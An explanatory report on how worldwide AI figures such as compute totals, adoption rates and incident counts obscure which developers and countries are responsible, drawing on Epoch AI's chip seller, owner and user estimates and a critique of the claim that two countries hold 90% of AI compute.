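# Global totals in AI reports and the division of responsibility among developers and nations

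## How global figures about AI are made and what they can hide

Governments, research institutes and companies publish regular surveys of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them sum up the state of the technology in a few worldwide numbers: how much computing power exists, how well the best systems do on tests, how many people use them, and how often something goes wrong. Each is an aggregate figure, a single number that covers many companies, countries or people. Disaggregation means breaking that number down by developer, country or affected group. Working out who is responsible for what in AI usually requires this breakdown, which tends to be harder to find than the total.

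Several reports from 2026 give global figures about AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) said that over a billion people use conversational AI each week, and that the best models score around 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one Nvidia chip. Its chapter on responsible AI cited 362 recorded AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of the year.

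The billion users are unevenly spread across countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 95% was achieved by whichever model held the record at the time, and many users will have had an older or cheaper one. The computing capacity belongs to whoever bought the chips. The 362 incidents include only those that somebody noticed and recorded.

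### Basic terms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of the three to count because AI chips are physical objects, come from a very concentrated supply chain, and draw a lot of electricity when thousands of them run in one building. People can copy and share datasets and trained models, which makes them harder to track.

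Two common measures of compute are the work done and the stock of chips. Engineers measure the work done in a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Chips differ in speed, so to measure the stock, the research group Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

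Training builds a model from large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. The same chips can often do either job, and the split between the two changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. A total for the world's chips therefore doesn't show how much of their capacity is used to build new models.

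In regulation, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own operations. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the software to sort its applicants is a deployer. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

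### Sums, highest scores, averages and counts

Four different operations lie behind the headline figures, and each loses different information.

Epoch AI calculates total AI compute by adding up estimated sales by five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), based on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. The upper end of most of its uncertainty ranges is about twice the lower end. The total also depends on when a chip is counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, only about 16 million were running by then, and if they take six months, about 12 million. All three figures are defensible estimates of the world's AI compute, but they don't show how much of it frontier developers used.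 The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total between them.

Capability charts plot the highest score at each moment, whichever model achieved it. The vertical axis of the United Nations panel's chart of test results, for example, is labelled "best published score". Such a line can climb steeply while most developers make no progress, and it can combine results from companies that have little to do with each other. Epoch AI's record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have held first place at different times, so no single company need have grown at that pace. The model with the top overall score may also trail on a particular skill. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall capability score, 166 against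 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but it trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167.

Adoption rates are averages, and here a little arithmetic turns up something the headline does not suggest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) gives a rate of 27.5% for the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% for the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. If the two groups together cover everyone in the world average, that average comes to 17.8% only when about a fifth of working-age people live in the North:

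0.2 × 27.5% + 0.8 × 15.4% ≈ 17.8%

The North then contributes 5.5 of those 17.8 points, or about 31% of all users. More than two thirds of users therefore live in the South, even though a person in the North is nearly twice as likely to use AI. Rates also vary within the groups. Microsoft's figure is 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% for the United States.

The denominator of a rate, the total used to calculate the share, matters as much as the spread. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% "population-level adoption" within three years, about three times Microsoft's world rate. The two figures can't both be the share of the same people doing the same thing, so putting them on one graph as if adoption had tripled would be a mistake.

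Incident figures count an embarrassment and a death equally, and they depend heavily on what the people running each database include. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. A rise in either count may reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more people looking for incidents.

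### An example with three developers

The four operations can give very different results. Suppose the world has three AI developers, A, B and C, which hold 6, 3 and 1 units of compute. A year later the total has doubled, and all of the growth is at A.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 6 | 16 |
| Developer B | 3 | 3 |
| Developer C | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 10 | 20 |
| Highest | 6 | 16 |
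| Average | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Number of developers | 3 | 3 |

The three companies' combined compute doubled from 10 to 20, but a journalist who wrote that AI developers had doubled their compute would be wrong about each of them. A grew from 6 to 16, about 2.7 times its former size, while B stayed at 3 and C at 1. The average of 6.7 is far from what any of them holds. The total would also be 20 if every company had doubled, to 12, 6 and 2, or if C alone had grown from 1 to 11.

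Splitting the total helps, but it doesn't determine who should be held responsible for it. A holds 80% of the compute in the second year and accounts for all of the growth. B and C would therefore pay a fifth of a government tax on compute held, but none of a tax on new compute. Assigning shares to particular actors is called attribution, and it always needs a stated rule.

Suppose A rents 10 of its 16 units to C. The three still own 16, 3 and 1 units, but they now use 6, 3 and 11, so the smallest owner has become the largest user. In a real arrangement of this kind, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and Anthropic as its user.

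### Four senses of responsibility

Calling a company or country responsible for something can mean that it caused the thing, could have prevented it, benefited from it, or is legally required to act. In everyday cases, these meanings often apply to the same party. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light could have braked and has to answer for it in court. With AI, these meanings can easily apply to different parties, because one company may build a model, another may host it, and a third party may misuse it.

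The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile-money platforms in local languages. The criminals caused the loss. One could argue that the model's developer contributed, since the scam might have been slower or clumsier without the model, but such an argument needs some limit on how far back it traces causes.

Who could have prevented the fraud depends on how the developer released the model. The panel rates a developer's ability to curb misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" when the model stays on the developer's own systems. It rates that ability as almost none when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because other people can retrain the model for malicious purposes and the developer can't see what they do with it. In that case, the mobile-money company is probably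 better placed than the developer to stop the fraud, because it can block a suspicious transfer.

The criminals gained most. A cloud company that rented them computing time also gained a little, though it may not have known about the crime. The panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. A scam run in Kenya with a general-purpose chatbot may well fall outside that rule, which would leave the duty to act with the Kenyan authorities.

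Even in lawful business, a company can benefit from computing that it does not control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service for its own customers. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI receives some of the revenue from this computing but has no operational control over it, and leaves open whether it should count as OpenAI's compute. The answer plausibly depends on the purpose. It should count at least in part when taxing profits, but not when deciding who must be able to switch a system off.

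The same distinctions matter a good deal between states. Under climate law's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on what it has contributed to the problem and what it can do about it.

### The dispute over "humanity"

The objection to global totals predates the current AI boom and was made sharply in environmental science. Between 1999 and 2003, an international research programme on the Earth's physical and living systems drew up 24 graphs covering 1750 to 2000. Twelve tracked human activity, such as population, economic output and water use, and twelve tracked the state of the planet, such as the carbon dioxide in the air. *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers expected a growing human imprint from the industrial revolution onwards, but not the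 dramatic upturn around 1950. The pattern was named the "Great Acceleration", and the graphs became a standard illustration of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth's workings.

Every one of those first graphs treated humanity as a single whole. In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) criticized this framing. They argued that it is a mistake to trace the burning of fossil fuels to traits of the human species, such as its ability to handle fire, because humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They also thought the framing was an obstacle to action, since nobody in particular has to change if everyone is the cause.

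Steffen and his co-authors, who had helped make the original graphs, addressed the criticism in their 2015 update. They extended the data to 2010 and split ten of the twelve graphs of human activity into three groups: the OECD countries, the large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), and the rest of the world. In 2010 the OECD countries had 18% of the world's population and 74% of its economic output, or about thirteen times as much output per person as the other countries combined. Steffen and colleagues wrote that most of the pressure on the planet came from the OECD countries, to the extent that this pressure follows consumption.

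The split also showed that most of the rise in paper production, phones and motor vehicles after 2000 took place outside the OECD. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, and by 2013 its emissions per person, at 7.2 tonnes, had passed Europe's 6.8. The OECD dominated the totals, but other countries increasingly drove the growth. The three-developer example shows the same difference between stock and growth.

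Country groups answer only part of Malm and Hornborg's complaint. A line for the OECD still puts an oil executive and a cleaner in the same category. The researchers also applied the OECD's 2010 membership list to the whole data set, in some cases back to 1750, two centuries before the organisation existed.

### When a total is the right number

Steffen and colleagues did not divide the twelve graphs of the planet's condition. Dividing some of them would not make sense. Carbon dioxide, for example, has one global concentration in the air, and the warming it causes depends on total emissions, regardless of who released them.

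A global total is also useful for forecasting shortages of AI chips, because buyers compete for the same production lines. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. A forecaster needs to know total demand and how much the factories can make. Whether an order comes from a frontier developer or from a social network that ranks advertisements matters much less. The memory makers also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices in all of those industries in 2025. A forecast for China needs its own total, however, because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and its chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain.

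Growth in the total is informative for the same reason. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months. Set against the growth of individual companies, the world figure becomes a ceiling. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their amount every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so that after *t* years it is

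0.2 × (4/3)^*t*

The two companies' combined share of the world's compute reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. Soon after that, there would be no more of other people's compute for them to take over, and they could grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

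## The world's AI chips counted by seller, owner and user

Nvidia sold the chips in Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX owns and Anthropic agreed to rent in May 2026. Each of the three companies could fairly include those chips when describing its part in AI. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate datasets on sellers, owners and users. It released the sales data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It added data on owners in April and on users in September.

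A company's share of the world's AI chips can differ greatly depending on whether a dataset counts them by seller, owner or user. OpenAI sells no AI chips and owns almost none, but it may well have used more of them at the end of 2025 than any other frontier developer. Google designed about a fifth of the computing capacity sold by then and owned about a quarter. Google DeepMind, its frontier AI lab, probably used only about a tenth of the capacity that was running.

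### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Amazon's Trainium2 chip is a useful example of the conversion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives its peak speed as 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for Nvidia's H100. One Trainium2 is therefore worth

1,299 / 1,979 ≈ 0.66 H100e

By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 of these chips for Anthropic at a campus in Indiana. Epoch AI counts them as 470,000 H100e. At Colossus 2, a newer SpaceX site near Memphis, about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, for a total of about 278,000 H100e. The Indiana campus had more than six times as many chips, but only about 1.7 times the compute.

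Epoch AI compares chips to the H100 because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It bases the comparison on 8-bit operations, which work on numbers stored in eight binary digits, because large developers now commonly use them for both training and inference. A different number format would usually give similar ratios between chips.

Leaving out memory makes more difference, because a chip that answers long requests spends much of its time moving data, so its arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to how many users it can serve. Epoch AI now has a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, for AI agents that work through long tasks. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

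The choice of measure also affects how much of the world's AI capacity each company appears to own. A Russian news article on the same finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), puts Nvidia's Blackwell generation at 50% of peak compute but 73% of inference capacity in mid-2026. A company with mostly recent Nvidia chips would therefore have a larger share on the new index than in H100e. But the index, too, is calculated from specifications and can overstate actual speed. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, one of the newest Blackwell chips reached only about half the calculated speed.

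### From sales to owners

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides such revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then uses prices to estimate how many of each model were sold. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, where much of the evidence is indirect.

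Counting by seller gives a total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, with Nvidia accounting for over 60% of the compute. In the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Together that is 4.5 million, more than a fifth of all sales to that point, so a world total can be badly out of date after three months. The total given at the January launch was "more than 15 million".

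Working out who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Epoch AI assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many buyers and tells investors only that large groups of them, such as the biggest cloud companies, bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. Epoch AI then checks the shares against each buyer's capital spending. Analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's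 capital spending while Meta was building rapidly for AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

None of these inputs is exact, so the researchers give each a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a possible total for chip sales and a possible share for each buyer, and multiplies them. They publish the middle result as the estimate and the central 90% of results as the range. Epoch AI cautions against reading too much into overlapping ranges. If Nvidia sold more chips than expected, the estimates for all its customers rise together, so one customer can be clearly ahead of another even where their ranges overlap.

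On these estimates, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Everyone else's share fell to 29%, but their compute still more than doubled because the world total grew so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of that coming from its own TPU chips. The other owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national laboratories, and Chinese companies. The Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

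"Owner" is a loose term here, because Epoch AI is trying to identify who controls the chips. Outside investors or a data-centre builder may own part of a site, and lenders may have a claim on it. Epoch AI advises against using the figures to value anyone's assets. Chips that a cloud company rents out stay in that company's total.

### From owners to users

That rule almost removes OpenAI and Anthropic from the owners' list. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, mostly on long contracts, and reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, mainly with Amazon and Google. Measured by use, both rank near the top. Epoch AI estimated the following for December 2025:

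| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

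Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet DeepMind comes second in the table. Epoch AI gets from one figure to the other in three steps. It starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, so the researchers split the running chips in two. They then assume that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the internal half:

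3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million

The rest went to outside cloud customers and to Google's other products, such as advertising and maps. Epoch AI admits that the 35% and 57% involve a lot of guesswork. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute. Adding the chips used to answer users' questions could bring DeepMind's share well above half, which is hard to reconcile with what Google has said about its cloud business.

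Meta splits its chips similarly. Large AI models choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, used between 33% and 80% of the running chips, but calls this assumption "pretty rough".

### The same 6.1 million as 31%, 38% or 51%

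The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's AI compute depends on which of Epoch AI's three world totals is used.

| World total | H100e | Five developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 million | 31% |
| Chips running after a one-quarter delay | 16 million | 38% |
| Chips running after a two-quarter delay | 12 million | 51% |

Epoch AI's figures can support the claim that five big developers use most of the world's AI compute, or that they use less than a third of it. A critic of the developers could cite the higher figure and a lobbyist the lower one. The lower figure compares chips in use with a total that includes chips still in boxes, so it understates the five developers' share of working compute.

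The critic's 51% has a less obvious fault. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind and Meta already allow for installation delays, usually of about one quarter. If the delay was really two quarters, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, so their labs must have used fewer too. The low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for the share of each fleet that was running, 55% for Google and 62% for Meta, correspond roughly to a two-quarter delay. With those values, DeepMind's estimate falls to about 1.26 million and Meta's to about 0.84 million, which lowers the five-developer total to 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million.

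The most defensible summary is probably "around 40%, and likely less than half". The individual estimates add more uncertainty. If all five were at the bottom of their ranges, the sum would be 4.3 million, or 27% of the 16 million. If all were at the top, it would be 8.8 million, or 55%. Either extreme is unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The remaining compute went to recommender systems, smaller developers, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, robotics and biology, among other things. Attributing the world total to the frontier developers would overstate their use by a factor of two or three.

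### Models that run on someone else's cloud

As with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, it is debatable whose total should include the chips that run Anthropic's models for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

When a cloud company sells access to a developer's models, Epoch AI follows the developer's accounting to decide whether the chips running them count toward the developer's total. Anthropic counts all of the revenue from these sales as its own, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share, so Epoch AI includes the chips in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total.

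Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. Epoch AI infers that sales through those partners were roughly $1 billion, a fifth to a quarter of what Anthropic earned from running its models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so the chips used for those sales were only about 10% of its total. For OpenAI, the missing chips might add up to 25%.

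In the published table, OpenAI has about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, but its lead is bigger under either rule that counts both companies' chips the same way. Taking the partners' chips out of Anthropic's figure raises the ratio to about 1.6. Leaving them in and adding the full 25% to OpenAI's figure raises it to about 1.8.

The companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI has argued that Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, reported as $30 billion, would have been $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules. OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April 2026 and stopped receiving any share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. That removes the main reason for taxing OpenAI on the computing used to run those models, though OpenAI would still be the obvious company to ask about a dangerous flaw in one of them.

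### Whether the owner or the user should answer for the chips

If owners paid a levy of $100 a year on each H100e, Google would have owed about $500 million at the end of 2025 and OpenAI almost nothing. If users paid, OpenAI would have owed $174 million and DeepMind $158 million, and Google's cloud customers and other divisions would have owed the levy on the rest of Google's fleet. For a tax, the choice between owners and users may matter less than these sums suggest, because a cloud company can pass some of the cost to its customers by raising prices.

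Other duties are harder to pass on. Anthropic decides what to train in Indiana, how to test it and when to release it, and Amazon would struggle to do any of that on its behalf. Only Anthropic can easily report its total compute use, because it added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026 and each supplier sees only the part it provides. These are good reasons to put duties about the model on the chips' user.

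The case for counting chips by owner is that the owner controls the hardware. A cloud company knows where its chips are and who pays for them, and it can cut off a customer or reassign the chips when a contract ends. Google could move capacity from advertising or cloud rental to DeepMind, while OpenAI has to find a company willing to rent it more. DeepMind's current use therefore understates what Google could put into frontier AI, and ownership is a better guide to that potential.

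Some proposals and rules already focus on chip rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, so that the US government can learn who is renting chips from cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discusses a November 2026 US rule that goes further by capping how much compute Chinese firms can rent. Such a rule needs the chip owner's cooperation because the government may have no power over a foreign customer.

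Whether responsibility falls on owners or users, adding their totals together counts some chips twice, because a Google chip that Anthropic rents appears in both. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by listing Nvidia chips under their owner or operator and not counting them again under tenants. As a result, a company like OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, gets little credit or blame for the ones it uses.

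### How much depends on what OpenAI has said

OpenAI supplied the key evidence for almost half of the 6.1 million H100e. It is the only one of the five developers to have published how its computing capacity changed over time. It gave that capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates which chips would have used that power, based on what Nvidia was selling at the time, and converts them into H100e.

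The conversion from power depends partly on whether OpenAI's figures cover only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks the first reading is about 90% likely. The second would reduce the estimate for OpenAI from 1.74 million to just over 1 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million, close to the higher figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

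The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small. Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic had about 74% of OpenAI's capacity according to the two companies' power figures, but its 2025 cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Its spending may have risen late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper. Two Amazon sites probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it rented many other chips, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

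The ranges in the table are generally narrower for companies that have disclosed more. SpaceX described its Memphis sites in filings for investors, and the top of SpaceXAI's range is only 1.3 times the bottom. (The documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median of 635,000, which does not change the shares above.) The ratio is 1.7 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Anthropic, 2.5 for DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta's lab. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business. OpenAI disclosed its figures voluntarily, and if it stopped, the largest estimate in the table would be much less certain. A law that assigned duties by compute used would therefore need compulsory reporting to work.

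### What has changed since December 2025

Epoch AI's *AI chips* says its sales data were last updated on 24 November 2026, and the newer figures suggest that the table of users is already out of date. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic may therefore have closed some of the gap with OpenAI, though spending is a rough guide to compute when companies pay different prices per chip.

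Google's supply has grown quickly too. Its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind used in total at the end of 2025. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, but it still needed more and agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for the use of 110,000 chips.

### Location, smuggling and rented chips abroad

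The owners dataset covers companies, and a company's chips may be in a different country from its headquarters. American hyperscalers, for example, commonly build data centres abroad. Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate each country's share of the hardware, but those shares don't show who uses it.

Smuggling causes some chips to be counted under the wrong owner. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, so a chip that is later smuggled is presumably still in the world total. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though such gaps can have innocent causes. Epoch AI now estimates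 smuggled chips separately, and its dataset of chip owners hides them by default.

Renting abroad is harder to trace because the chips never move. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5% for Chinese companies, or about 1 million H100e, left out both smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. ChinaTalk tried to include both and estimated about 2.8 million, but was confident in that number only to within a factor of ten. It later put rented cloud capacity at two-fifths of China's AI compute. All five developers in Epoch AI's table of users have American owners. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia appears in none of the three datasets, and the chips it rents count towards the cloud company that owns them.

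## The claim that two countries hold 90% of AI compute

Public debate usually divides AI compute by country, often attributing 75% to the United States and 15% to China. The United Nations panel used these figures in July 2026. Journalists and think tanks add them and say that two countries hold 90%.

Both figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which counted large computer systems by location. About 75% of the computing performance in its sample was in the United States. The study did not measure who controlled the systems or how much of the compute behind the leading AI models each country had, though people often cite it for one or the other. A newer estimate puts the two countries' joint share at 82%, and some other ways of counting put it at about half.

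### How the researchers found the systems

No comprehensive public dataset of AI supercomputers existed, so Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs are the chips Nvidia sells for AI). The searches covered 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model then extracted system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 possible systems, which the team checked by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

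To qualify for the database, a system needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100e, and the leader, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. The researchers removed planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful reports from the database's 825 entries, which left 470.

Each country's total comes from multiplying the number of chips in each system by their advertised peak speed and adding up the results. The percentages are based on 16-bit arithmetic, which nearly all of the systems support. The American systems came to 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second, the Chinese ones to 1.9 × 10²⁰ and those in the European Union to 5.6 × 10¹⁹.

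China's share of compute is larger when measured at 16-bit precision than in H100 equivalents (H100e). In H100e, the totals were 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a lead of nearly 8 to 1 instead of about 5 to 1. The conversion to H100e divides each chip's speed in its fastest mode by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip without an 8-bit mode scores only about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Many of the Chinese systems probably use such chips.

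### What a sample of 10–20% can show

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They compared it with public estimates of how many chips had been made and how many the big companies owned. The list included at least a fifth of Nvidia's H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It included 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

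A small sample can still give the right percentages if it misses systems evenly across countries. The researchers think theirs is broadly representative, but they found a reliable national total to check it against only for China. From 2020 to 2024, the sample contained between 10% and 20% of China's total 16-bit performance, as estimated by the market research firm IDC.

A range of 10–20% still leaves room for a large error. If the researchers found Chinese systems only half as well as those elsewhere, China's 15 should count double, and its share becomes

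30 / (75 + 30 + 10) ≈ 26%

If the researchers found Chinese systems only half as well as others, China's share would rise to about 26% and the American share would fall to 65%. If they found Chinese systems twice as well as others, China's share would be about 8% and the American share 81%. The joint share would barely change, at 91% and 89% respectively. It is much more sensitive to what the researchers missed in the rest of the world. If they found systems there only half as well as in the United States and China, the joint share would be 82%.

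A single system, Colossus, supplied about a fifth of the American total. Without it, the American and Chinese shares would have been roughly 70% and 19%. China's share in the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling back, and the researchers are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of thin coverage.

They also warn that a system's location settles neither who owns it nor who uses it, since many are available through cloud services.

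### How hosting became control

That warning mostly disappeared as the figures spread, and the researchers may have contributed to this. A summary of the work, quoted by Human Progress, describes the United States as "owning about 75%" of the total. Epoch AI's website describes the 75% as a share of "global GPU cluster performance".

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's index of government-backed AI projects, cites that web page for a stronger claim, that 90% of the compute "needed to develop and deploy frontier AI" is in the two countries. According to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a large Japanese bank, the United States "controls" about 75% of global frontier AI compute. The UN panel was more careful and gave its figures for "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window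 to govern the technology is closing* (2026) then reported those figures as 90% of the compute that trains the most capable systems.

The panel's wording is closest to the data, but "top 500" is misleading. The study covers the systems that the researchers could find, and many of the largest owners had disclosed little about theirs. Readers may also confuse the phrase with the TOP500, a long-running list of scientific supercomputers on which China has only 2% of the performance.

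The claims about frontier AI have less support. Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a system in their dataset. They found no match for OpenAI's GPT-4o or for any of the three Claude models on the list. If frontier compute were counted by user, the American share would probably be much higher than 75%, since the five developers that used the most compute at the end of 2025 all had American owners.

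CNAS's use of "deploy" is even harder to defend, because the country totals measure only peak arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, can match the H100 on some inference work with a seventh of the H100's raw computing power. Public reports suggested that Nvidia had made about a million H20s, but the researchers could not confirm that the country totals include any of them.

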